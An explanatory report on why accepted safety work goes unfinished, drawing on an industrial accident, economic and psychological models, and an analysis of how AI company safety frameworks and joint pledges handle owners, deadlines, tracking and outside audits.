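# Follow-through on safety commitments: owners, deadlines, public tracking and independent checks

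## What counts as carrying out a safety commitment

Follow-through on a safety commitment is the work between an organisation's decision to reduce a risk and the day the protection is in place. In 2006 a team reviewing hazards at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, asked the plant to consider locking open a valve on each of two heat exchangers, so that a relief valve could keep them from bursting. The plant marked the item "Complete" in January 2010, though staff had locked the valve on only one of the two. The other exchanger ruptured on 13 June 2013 and two employees died, as the CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) recounts. (The CSB is the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, the US federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.)

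Williams knew of the hazard, had a remedy and kept a list of open tasks. Why do organisations get that far and then not finish? The question matters most for voluntary frameworks, the published safety commitments that an organisation adopts without being legally required to, because outsiders usually have no power to order the work done. AI companies now rely on such frameworks for some of their most serious risks. Four measures might help: a named owner for each task, a target date, public tracking of progress, and independent verification that the work is done. The evidence on whether they do is easier to understand once a few terms are defined.

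An AI company's safety framework sets out how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company piloted a framework that September. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey that is updated over time. The first companies published voluntarily. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. California's Senate Bill 53 has since required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though each developer still describes its own approach to the topics the law lists. Companies also revise their frameworks often. METR's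 *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4.

### Commitments, goals, recommendations and action items

A commitment is a public statement that an organisation will do a particular thing, while a goal is something it only hopes to achieve. "We will have an outside firm test every new model" is a commitment. "We aim to widen outside testing" is a goal, so a company that says this and never widens its testing has broken no promise. Some commitments are ongoing and can't be completed once and for all. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), for example, AI companies committed to internal and external red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a system, and they intended their commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. People can complete action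 items, which are discrete tasks that each carry out part of such a commitment.

A recommendation comes from a reviewer, and the recipient may accept or reject it. Once accepted, it breaks down into action items. At Geismar the recommendation covered two exchangers, but the plant tracked it as a single entry. Two entries, one for each valve, would have made it harder to record a half-finished job as finished. Marking an entry finished is called closure, and it does not necessarily mean that the control is in place.

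### From a known risk to a working control

Controlling a risk takes eight steps. Someone identifies the risk, and someone proposes a control. Managers accept the proposal, assign it and fund it. Staff do the work, someone checks it, and the organisation maintains the control for as long as the risk lasts. Work can be left undone at any step, as it was at several steps at the Geismar plant.

In 2001 Williams installed valves that let one exchanger run while the other stood by, but those valves could also cut the standby exchanger off from its relief valve. That year's hazard review missed the danger, identifying nothing worse than a minor process upset. The 2006 team recognized it, but its facilitator wrongly believed that both exchangers ran at once, which weakened the team's proposal. The team suggested locks, whereas the CSB judged that relief valves on each exchanger would have been a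 more robust safeguard and harder to install wrongly. The recommendation also began with the word "Consider", so, read literally, it only required the recipient to think about it.

At the acceptance step, the usual failure is that nobody makes a decision. If a manager neither accepts nor rejects a proposal, there is no commitment to follow up, and if the manager accepts a smaller version, part of the risk may remain. The next steps are assignment and funding. ABS Group's *Recommendation Implementation Issue*, a guidance page for accident investigators, gives short anonymous examples of problems with these steps. One facility kept its action items in a simple document table that only one person could open, so managers had difficulty finding out which tasks were theirs. Elsewhere, a tank collapsed under vacuum before anyone had fitted the vacuum breakers that an earlier analysis had recommended.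 The page lists delays in funding and design among the typical causes of such gaps. It recommends interim measures, such as a temporary procedure or a shutdown, because the risk remains until the permanent fix is in place.

Doing the work and checking it are separate steps, and at Geismar a check might have led to the work being done properly. The plant's own rules required a review of any significant change and a second review before start-up that included inspecting the equipment. Williams carried out neither for the locks. The next hazard review, in 2011, relied on the tracking system, listed locks on both exchangers as existing safeguards and asked for the engineering drawing to show them. In May 2012 a records coordinator noticed that the plant's own list called for a lock only on the exchanger in service, and wrote the drawing note to match. Management also approved that item as complete.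 The note contradicted the listed safeguard a year before the explosion, but nobody recorded the contradiction in the tracking spreadsheet. The CSB concluded that companies should verify work in the field before they close an item.

Maintenance is the easiest step to forget, because the item is already off the list by then. A lock that belongs on whichever exchanger is in service has to be moved every time the two exchangers swap roles. Written controls need upkeep too. In another of the ABS Group examples, a company changed how it wrote procedures so that they would include the right warnings, but an audit a year later found hundreds of procedures without them.

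In *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013) surveyed Dutch safety professionals. They divided the path from an incident to a lasting remedy into 11 steps in four stages, and analysed 303 full responses from seven sectors. Of the respondents, 65% said investigation worked well in practice, 60% said the same of planning, 51% of carrying out the plan and 38% of evaluating the result. Because each stage depends on the one before, the researchers multiplied the four shares (0.65 × 0.60 × 0.51 × 0.38 ≈ 0.08) and concluded that organisations use less than 10% of what they could learn.

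That figure is less reliable than it looks because it rests on opinions and treats a share of respondents as if it were a share of lessons. Multiplying also assumes that a firm good at one stage is no more likely to be good at the next. If the same firms tend to do everything well, the share that manage all four stages could be as high as 38%. The decline across the stages is more believable than the final figure, and formal arrangements also become less common, with 98% of respondents saying their organisation had a set process for reporting incidents and 53% saying it had one for evaluation. Respondents also commented that evaluation, where it happened, often checked only whether someone had taken the action, not whether it worked. In case studies at three companies, Drupsteen and colleagues found that planned actions got lost among many others, and that which ones went ahead depended on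 the time and money available.

### Four devices and a criterion

Each of the four practices guards against a different way that a commitment can go unfulfilled. A named owner is the one person or post answerable for finishing an action item, so that it doesn't become a shared task that nobody takes up. A target date, set in advance, shows when an item is late. Public tracking is a published record of each item's status, including items that are late, changed or withdrawn, so that outsiders can see a slip without having to ask. Independent verification is a check that an item has been completed, made by someone who did not do the work and does not answer to those who did.

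Owners, deadlines, public tracking and independent checks all depend on a fifth element, the completion criterion, which is the observable fact that determines whether an item is finished. For Geismar, it could have been "a lock on the outlet valve of each exchanger, seen by a person standing in front of it". Without a criterion, an owner and a checker can disagree in good faith about whether the job is done. None of the five elements helps much with the first two steps, so a company can complete the wrong control on time and under inspection.

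Industrial safety has long used most of these devices. Lamar University's *Job Aid*, a short guide from its offshore-safety programme, is for teams that judge a facility's safety culture by reading its incident reports from the previous five years. The reviewers ask whether each corrective action is clear and traceable to the investigation, whether one person is responsible for it, whether the completion date is realistic and whether management has endorsed the plan. They also look for a tracking tool, a description of the work that resolved the problem, independent verification and a way of telling managers where each action stands. The facility should also have a method for extending due dates, which is sensible because an owner who needs more time and has no legitimate way to get it can only miss the date or close the item before the work is done.

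The guide suggests reviewing about ten completed actions in all. A sample of ten will reveal a facility that often marks unfinished actions as complete, but it can easily miss a rarer fault. If one in ten completed actions is not really in place, a random sample of ten from a long list will contain no bad items about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). The tracking it describes is also internal, for managers, with no public record. The guide is of limited use as evidence because it documents what practitioners in an established field expect to find, but has no data on whether facilities that meet the list finish more of their work.

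The nearest model for public tracking is an accident investigator's register of its recommendations. The CSB tracks all its recommendations and publishes their status. One that it issued to the Geismar plant on 19 October 2016 became "Closed – Acceptable Action" on 19 June 2017 (CSB, 2017), so an outsider can see that closure took eight months.

### An AI undertaking rewritten

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on the safety of advanced AI models. In the third of its four layers of controls and audits, each company undertakes to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The accord does not set up a common government-appointed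 auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The companies' undertaking to partner with auditors is a commitment, since they say they will do it. But a company could fairly say it had partnered with an auditor after signing a contract and receiving a report on two minor controls. A hypothetical action item that carries out part of the undertaking is to obtain an outside audit of the controls meant to stop models under test from getting into other people's computer systems.

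| Element | Invented action item |
|---|---|
| Named owner | The company's head of security, by name |
| Target date | 30 June 2027 |
| Completion criterion | The auditor has delivered a signed report giving, for every control on a list fixed in advance, the test it ran and whether the control worked |
| Public tracking | An entry on the company's website, updated monthly, with the original date kept beside any new one |
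| Independent verification | A second firm, hired by the board's independent committee, confirms that the report covers the whole list and repeats ten of the tests |

The work in this item is itself an audit, and the first auditor is one of those carrying it out. So a second firm has to confirm that the audit covered what it was supposed to cover.

The rewritten item is much narrower than the undertaking, and a company that writes its own list of controls can leave out the awkward ones. The item also counts as finished when the report arrives, even if the report shows that half the controls failed. Repairs and next year's audit would each need separate items with their own owners and dates. A broad commitment therefore becomes a long list, and someone has to judge how much of the list is done.

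### What a completion rate counts

A completion rate is the number of finished items divided by the number undertaken, and it means little unless its author explains what happened to the items that changed. For example, a hypothetical company publishes 20 action items with dates. By the end of the period, it has finished 10 on time and 3 late, withdrawn 3, and set new dates for 2 that are still open. The other 2 are overdue.

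| What the company counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on time, out of all items | 10 ÷ 20 | 50% |
| Finished at all, out of all items | 13 ÷ 20 | 65% |
| Finished, leaving out withdrawn items | 13 ÷ 17 | 76% |
| Finished, leaving out withdrawn and re-dated items | 13 ÷ 15 | 87% |

Every figure is arithmetically correct, and the company did the same work in each row. Leaving out withdrawn items can be fair, since an item no longer has a purpose if the company cancelled the model it concerned. But a company can also withdraw an item because it was difficult, and readers cannot tell from the rate alone which reason applied. Leaving out re-dated items is harder to defend, because the company could then raise its rate from 87% to 100% just by giving its 2 overdue items new dates as well.

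Now suppose an independent checker inspects all 13 items recorded as finished and finds that 2 are not in place, as happened with the valve at Geismar. The verified share of all 20 items is then 11 ÷ 20, or 55%. Without the checker, the company could have published 65% or even 87% in good faith, because its own records supported either figure.

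## Why accepted safety work goes unfinished: explanations from theory

When a manager accepts a safety recommendation, the team assigned to it has to choose each week between that work and everything else it could be doing. Scholars have offered several explanations for why the safety work so often goes unfinished. Competitors who skip it may gain ground, or several people may each leave it to the others. The work takes effort now, but its benefits come later. The policy behind it may exist mainly to satisfy outsiders, and whoever promised to do it may lose nothing by making or breaking the promise. A simple model makes these explanations easier to compare.

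### When a team does the work

Suppose a team does a piece of safety work only if

B + pL > c

where B is the team's own benefit from the work, c is what the work costs the team, p is the chance that someone notices if the team doesn't finish, and L is what the team loses if someone does. The benefit to the public appears nowhere in the condition, so a team can neglect a task that is well worth doing for everybody else.

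Let B be 20, p be 0.1, L be 300 and c be 100. The team compares 20 + 0.1 × 300 = 50 with the cost of 100 and does not do the work. If public tracking raises p to 0.4, the sum becomes 20 + 0.4 × 300 = 140, which exceeds the cost, so the team does the work.

Now suppose five teams share the task and would split the loss equally, so each risks only 60. Even with tracking, each team weighs 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 against 100, so no team does the work.

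| | Five teams share the loss (60 each) | One owner bears the whole loss (300) |
|---|---|---|
| No tracking (p = 0.1) | 26 | 50 |
| Tracking (p = 0.4) | 44 | 140 |

Only the combination of tracking and a single owner gets past 100. Both are needed in this model because the chance of being noticed is multiplied by the loss. If five teams shared the loss, even certain detection would not be enough (20 + 60 = 80). The result depends on the numbers. If the loss were 900, a single owner would do the work without any tracking (20 + 90 = 110). A company could also lower c for the team, without changing p or L, by paying for the work from a central budget.

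### Rivals who skip the work

Competition raises c. A company that spends three months on safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Economists usually describe this problem with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), two partners in a joint enterprise each choose high or low effort. They get 7 each if both choose high effort and 6 each if both choose low. If only one chooses high effort, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each partner does better with low effort whatever the other does, so both end up with 6 although both would prefer 7. Talking doesn't help, because a partner who promises high effort has no reason to keep the promise. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its pledge to pause development, saying that rivals would press ahead.

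The main objection is that real players often don't treat the game as a dilemma. According to Farrell and Rabin, empirical studies suggest that people playing for moderate stakes want to cooperate as long as the other player does. Their situation is then closer to the stag hunt. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt a stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. Neither gains by deserting a partner who is hunting the stag, so each mainly needs to be confident about what the other will do.

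The team model can show the difference. Suppose that 60 of the 100 in costs is business lost to rivals who skip the work. If the rivals do the work too, the cost falls to 40, and the team goes ahead even without tracking, since 50 is more than 40. For companies in that position, an industry-wide public record might be enough, because each could see the others doing the work. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the record would help only if a company that fell behind faced some penalty.

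Competition also does not explain some cases, such as the missing lock on a second valve at the Geismar plant. The lock would have cost little, and no rival gained from its absence.

### When everyone is responsible

The classic evidence on shared responsibility comes from *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). Each student sat alone in a room for a group discussion over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one of the recorded speakers appeared to have a seizure. Before that voice cut off, 85% of students who thought only they could hear it left the room to report the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

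Darley and Latané suggested that a group dilutes both the responsibility for acting and the blame for doing nothing. In the team model, this dilution cuts L from 300 to 60. They also suggested that each listener could suppose someone else was already helping, which lowers B, since there is little point in doing a job twice. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. The researchers' impression was that these students were still undecided, rather than that they had decided against helping. Safety recommendations that nobody accepts or rejects may be stuck because people are similarly undecided.

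But a group can still be likely to help even when each member is less likely to act. The researchers used the formula 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ for the chance that at least one of n listeners helps, where P is the chance for each. With five listeners at 31%, that gives 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as the 85% for a lone listener. The larger group was slower, however. After 45 seconds the victim had about a 50% chance of help from a lone listener and none from a group of five. The comparison with safety work is loose, because someone willing to take a moment to report a seizure may not be willing to give up the months of work or the quarter's budget that fixing a hazard can take.

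The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) gave another argument for a single owner in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They proved that in their model an employer should never make two workers jointly responsible for the same task. Paying workers by results exposes them to random errors in how those results are measured, and the employer has to compensate them for that risk. If two workers share a task, the employer has to compensate both. The proof assumes identical workers and tasks that are small compared with what one person can do, so it has little bearing on a project that needs a whole department. It also doesn't help much when the single owner already has more recommendations than anyone could finish.

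### Putting it off

A person can fully intend to do a task and still postpone it every week. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin explain this by present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to whatever happens now. The formula they use multiplies all costs and benefits after today by a number β (beta) below 1. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised it in 1968 to study how generations treat one another.

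Take a task that costs 100 in effort and a person whose β is 0.8. Doing it this week feels like a cost of 100. Doing it next week feels like 0.8 × (100 + d), where d is the harm from a week's delay. The person acts now only if

100 < 80 + 0.8d

and so only if d is more than 25. If delay costs 10 a week, waiting feels like 88 and the person waits. The same comparison comes round the following week, with the same result, and the delay never ends. After ten weeks it has cost as much as the task itself.

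If missing a target date adds a penalty of 30, the burden of waiting in the last week before that date would be 0.8 × (100 + 10 + 30) = 112, so the person does the task. In earlier weeks, waiting still looks easier. A target date therefore gets the work done, but only just in time. It fails if the person can move the date without penalty, or if the task takes three weeks and no earlier dates mark its stages.

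The strongest objection to this explanation is that people must misjudge themselves to postpone a task endlessly. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone who has to write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films improve each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and the person's β is 0.5. Someone who expects to behave better next week keeps going to the cinema until the last Saturday, and so misses the best film. Someone who foresees the problem writes the report on the second Saturday. In the task costing 100, a person with that foresight would accept a delay of two weeks (0.8 × 120 = 96) but not three (0.8 × 130 = 104). Organisations might be expected to show some foresight, since they have calendars and managers who have watched earlier projects slip.

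But the foresight has to be quite accurate. Under the rule in *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000), a person whose β is 0.80 but who believes it will be 0.84 in future never does the task. This person expects to finish within two weeks, finds that delay acceptable, and makes the same mistake the next week. Experiments on deadlines are a better guide to how common such mistakes are.

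A more surprising result in the same paper is that people may put off important goals more than minor ones. Suppose a team can make a quick fix that costs 30 and reduces harm by 10 a week, or a thorough one that costs 100 and reduces harm by 20 a week. If only the quick fix were available, the team would make it at once, because waiting a week would forgo a benefit of 10, which is above the threshold of 7.5. With both available, the team plans to make the thorough fix because it is better in the long run. But waiting a week forgoes a benefit of only 20, which is below that fix's threshold of 25, so the team keeps putting it off and ends up with neither. Interim measures like those ABS Group recommends would avoid this, as long as the team doesn't see them as competing with the permanent fix.

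### Policies for show

An organisation may also adopt a policy without needing anyone to carry it out. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations take on departments, job titles and procedures partly because society expects them to. Having these brings legitimacy, and with it money and protection from blame, whether or not they do anything useful. Meyer and Rowan gave the example that organisations need safety rules, safety departments and no-smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces the rules.

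A policy written to meet general expectations often fits the actual work badly, and close inspection would document the mismatch. So organisations keep policy and work separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Goals become vague, managers leave technical matters to professionals, and inspection becomes a formality. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often cooperate by taking credentials at face value. In the team model, p stays low because hardly anyone wants to check. B may also be low, because a company gets most of the credit for a safety framework on the day it publishes it.

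An organisation can also deal with the mismatch by promising reform. Meyer and Rowan considered this only a partial solution, because an organisation that promises to improve its arrangements admits that the present ones fall short. A company that sets dated safety goals makes the same admission. That might be weak evidence that it intends to meet them, since a company interested only in appearances would find it easier to claim that everything already works.

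A policy adopted for show can still change what people do, as Meyer and Rowan acknowledged, because staff who publicly commit to it also commit to making things work behind the scenes. An AI company's safety staff, for example, can quote the published framework when they ask for more people or a later release. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall. Decoupling is less likely where outsiders can judge the product, and they contrasted schools with car makers, whose customers and governments can inspect each car. Outsiders can easily see whether a valve has a lock on it, but it is much harder for them to judge whether a company has adequately tested an AI model for dangerous abilities, so there is more room for decoupling in AI testing.

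### Promises that cost nothing

A safety framework is also a message to customers, governments and staff. Economists call a message cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to send, does not bind the sender and cannot be verified. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a job applicant wants the more demanding job whatever her ability. She will claim high ability either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. A company that wants the public to think it is careful, whether or not it is, has the same credibility problem.

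Farrell and Rabin use two tests for statements about future behaviour. A statement is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants it to be believed only when it is true. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner" passes both tests when said to a friend who wants to eat together. "We will test every model before release" may fail both, because a company that does not intend to test would still like to be believed, and being believed does not make testing any less expensive.

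Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a speaker who wants to exaggerate can still convey some information credibly through rough statements if the wish to exaggerate is small. The statements have to become less precise as that wish grows. This is one possible reason for phrases such as "appropriate safeguards", although lawyers' caution would produce the same wording.

One reason not to dismiss safety promises as cheap talk is that AI companies and the public share some interests, such as avoiding a disaster. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture slides, makes the general point that talk can inform when interests partly match, and that they do so more often than one might think. Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. A commitment with a date and a completion criterion is also no longer cheap talk in the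 strict sense, because someone can check it once the date has passed. Its effect then depends on whether anyone checks and on what the company loses if it has failed.

### How tracking could do harm

In the models so far, tracking either helps or does nothing. The multitask problem, the main subject of Holmström and Milgrom's paper, is a reason to think tracking could make safety worse. A homeowner can easily tell whether a builder finishes on time, but can't easily measure care, such as courtesy or attention to detail. A builder on a fixed fee will willingly give some time to both. Once the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on punctuality always pays better than an hour spent on care, so in the model the builder spends no time on care. Holmström and Milgrom assume that a job done with no care is worthless, so the best bonus is zero, even for a builder who doesn't mind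 risk.

That extreme result follows from treating the builder's hours as perfectly interchangeable. A more general version of the model has one task that an employer can measure and one that it can't. Whether the employer should reward the measured task depends on the sign of

V₁ − sV₂

where V₁ and V₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and the unmeasured task, and s is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. Suppose an hour spent closing tracked items is worth 5, and it displaces half an hour of careful checking worth 12 an hour. The sum is 5 − 6 = −1, so rewarding closure does net harm. But s can also be negative. If keeping a list makes a team write down what "finished" means, careful work may become easier, and rewarding one task then encourages both.

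If tracking counts finished items, the team has a reason to choose easy ones. For example, a list might have one item that takes 100 days and removes 50 units of risk, and four that take 25 days each and remove 5 units each. A team with 100 days can finish the hard item and report a completion rate of 20%, or finish the four easy ones and report 80%. Finishing the easy items gives the higher completion rate but removes only 20 units of risk, compared with 50 for the hard one.

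The team can also weaken an item before starting on it. Tracking adds the same pL to the team's sum whether the item is "install a relief valve on each exchanger" or "remind operators about the valves", so the most attractive action is the one that satisfies the entry with the least money and effort. An item that begins with "Consider", like the one at Geismar, requires almost none of either.

Early closure is the most serious of these problems, because p in the model is the chance that someone notices an open item, and a team can hide the item by marking it closed. Suppose that B = 20, c = 100, L = 300 and tracking gives p = 0.4. Suppose also that there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone discovers a false closure, and that the loss is again 300.

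| The team's choice | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the work | 20 − 100 | −80 |
| Leave the item open | −0.4 × 300 | −120 |
| Mark it closed without finishing | −0.1 × 300 | −30 |

The team does best by closing the item before finishing the work. Tracking was enough to get the work done in the earlier version of the model only because the team had no way to misreport. Here, honest completion is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above 80 ÷ 300, or about 27%, which could be achieved by inspecting roughly one closed item in three. A heavier loss for false closure would also work. If that loss were 900, a one-in-ten chance of discovery would give the team an expected loss of 90, more than the 80 it loses by finishing. The team need not be lying, since a team with a reason not to look closely can mark unfinished work as complete in good faith.

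Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and those that are hard to measure to another. For safety work, that suggests separating the person who chases dates from the person who judges whether a control is any good. They warn that this split isn't always possible, because speed and quality are often part of the same task. In those cases, weaker rewards work better in their model, which would mean publishing the list without tying bonuses to it.

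### Predictions for each device

The explanations can all be true at once, even in the same organisation, but they lead to different expectations about what a named owner, a target date, public tracking and independent verification would change.

| If the main cause is | Named owner | Target date | Public tracking | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Little effect | Companies move dates when rivals pull ahead | Helps if it covers rivals, or if slipping brings a penalty | Helps if it covers rivals too |
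| Spread responsibility | Large effect | Little effect if a whole group holds the date | Little effect without an owner | Little effect unless one person must answer for the findings |
| Postponement | Little effect without a date | Large effect if missing it costs something, with work bunched just before it | Helps by making a missed date costly | Helps by preventing false closure at the deadline |
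| Decoupling | A name without authority or budget | Dates that slip without consequence | A tidy record and little change in the work | Large effect if checkers see the work itself, so companies resist it |
| Cheap talk | Little effect unless the owner personally loses by failing | Makes the promise checkable | Helps if readers punish broken promises | Large effect, because readers can believe the result |
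| Multitask problem | Owners favour the items that count | More punctual but weaker work | Higher completion rates, easier items and early closure | Fewer false closures, but still easy items |

A rise in the completion rate would fit almost every row, so more detailed evidence is more useful for distinguishing between the explanations. Work bunched just before its due dates would suggest postponement. If completion rates rise while inspectors find more "closed" items that aren't in place, the multitask problem is the more likely explanation. Adding owners' names to a list that is already public would be a good test of spread responsibility, because the other explanations give little reason to expect names alone to have much effect.

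Decoupling and cheap talk are harder to tell apart, since in both cases a company says more than it does, but they imply different responses to outside inspection. If the problem is cheap talk, a careful company should welcome inspectors, because outsiders can't tell it from a careless one by its statements alone. Under decoupling, even a company that believes in its own policy has a reason to keep inspectors away from the work.

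## What AI safety frameworks say about owners, dates and checks

Since 2023, AI companies have signed several joint safety pledges, and twelve of them have published their own frameworks. These texts show what the companies promised but not whether they did it. Their wording still matters for follow-through, because outsiders can only tell that a task is overdue if the text makes clear what the task was and when it was due.

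### Joint pledges from 2023 to 2026

Seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to the first White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In the original White House text, the companies make their commitments "immediately", which sets a start date but no deadline. That is reasonable for red-teaming, which is ongoing, but less so for the promise to develop ways of telling users that a sound or image came from an AI system. A company could still be developing these years later without breaking its promise.

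The companies also promised public reports on the abilities and limits of their significant new models. A company could publish all of these reports without revealing whether it had started on the labelling. Some of the commitments involved third-party oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Anyone could check this promise because it had a deadline and a clear test of completion, and researchers later listed six signatories that had published nothing. The rest of the document is less strict. The companies agreed to assign roles and responsibilities but did not have to disclose who held them. They agreed to be open about how they carried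 out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They also agreed to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so a company could comply by saying that none are.

The September 2026 accord between President Trump and six companies has gone by two names in the press. They belong to one document, a single page headed "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. Each company undertakes to do four things:

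1. run "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
2. empower an internal team to make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. designate an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

The accord's wording, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), sets no date for any of the four layers and does not require anyone to publish audit results. The auditors report to the board committee, although the signatories expect the four layers to give customers and the public confidence too, according to The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Those who personally signed the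 document include Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. A chief executive's signature falls short of naming an owner, because it covers every commitment at once and the chief executive will not be the one who checks whether a particular control works.

The White House published deadlines a little over nine weeks later, after officials met the companies on 3 December. Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House also said the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met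 with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because this is only a goal, a company whose committee first meets in March will not have broken a commitment.

These target dates make the accord much easier to follow, but they cover the easy parts of the work. A company meets the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and, as Stan points out, the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Oddly, the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the one for the minimum standards, so for the first few weeks there may be little to audit against. The board committee could also hold its first review on the day the standards are due, without an audit report.

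Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when the testing promise applies to it.

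### Twelve company frameworks

The companies' own frameworks are longer and more specific than the joint pledges. A group of researchers scored the twelve published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The 2026 version of their study covers Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. It uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

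The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention a topic, 25% if it addresses it partially, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

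Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A typical company could therefore improve its framework a great deal using only existing text, though it would still fall well short of the benchmark, which the researchers describe as aspirational.

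Governance scores ranged from 7% to 49%, with a median of 20%. One governance criterion is whether the company has a clearly defined owner for every key risk. Microsoft scored highest on this criterion, at 75%, because its framework gives designated senior executives authority over risks. Anthropic and NVIDIA got 50%, and the other nine companies got 25% or less. The median was 10%. Anthropic had created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, but the researchers could not tell from the text whether the officer owned the risks or advised the people who did.

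The dates in the frameworks are mostly intervals for repeated work. Microsoft committed to re-evaluating its models at least every six months, and Naver every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on how often they would test. An interval works partly like a target date, since it sets a day after which a test is overdue. It doesn't help with safeguards that a company has yet to build. The researchers found that companies often promised to develop these later without specifying them in advance.

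Completion criteria are clearer for some safety measures than for others. Companies described their security measures, such as protections against model theft, far more precisely than their measures against misuse. The best existing practice scored 74% for security and 40% for misuse. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept. Without a verifiable limit, outsiders can't judge whether a safeguard is good enough to count as finished.

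Outside checks were more common than owners, but they were narrow. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promised annual external audits of whether it complies with its framework. Anthropic promised roughly annual reviews, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, an auditor could confirm that the company wrote a report on its safeguards without assessing whether the safeguards work. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

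Risk ownership and external audit have little effect on a company's overall percentage. Risk ownership makes up a quarter of the decision-making score, which is a quarter of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total (0.25³ ≈ 1.6%). External audit accounts for another 2.5%. A company that went from zero to full marks on both would gain about four points out of 100, so the individual criteria are a better guide to follow-through than the ranking.

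The scores have other limitations. The researchers took texts at face value, so a careful company that publishes little will score lower than a careless one that writes well. Scoring also takes judgement, although the researchers published their reasons for each score. They disclosed that their group had helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall and had the top mark for external audit. That is a reason to give G42's rank less weight, but it doesn't affect the finding that most frameworks lack named owners.

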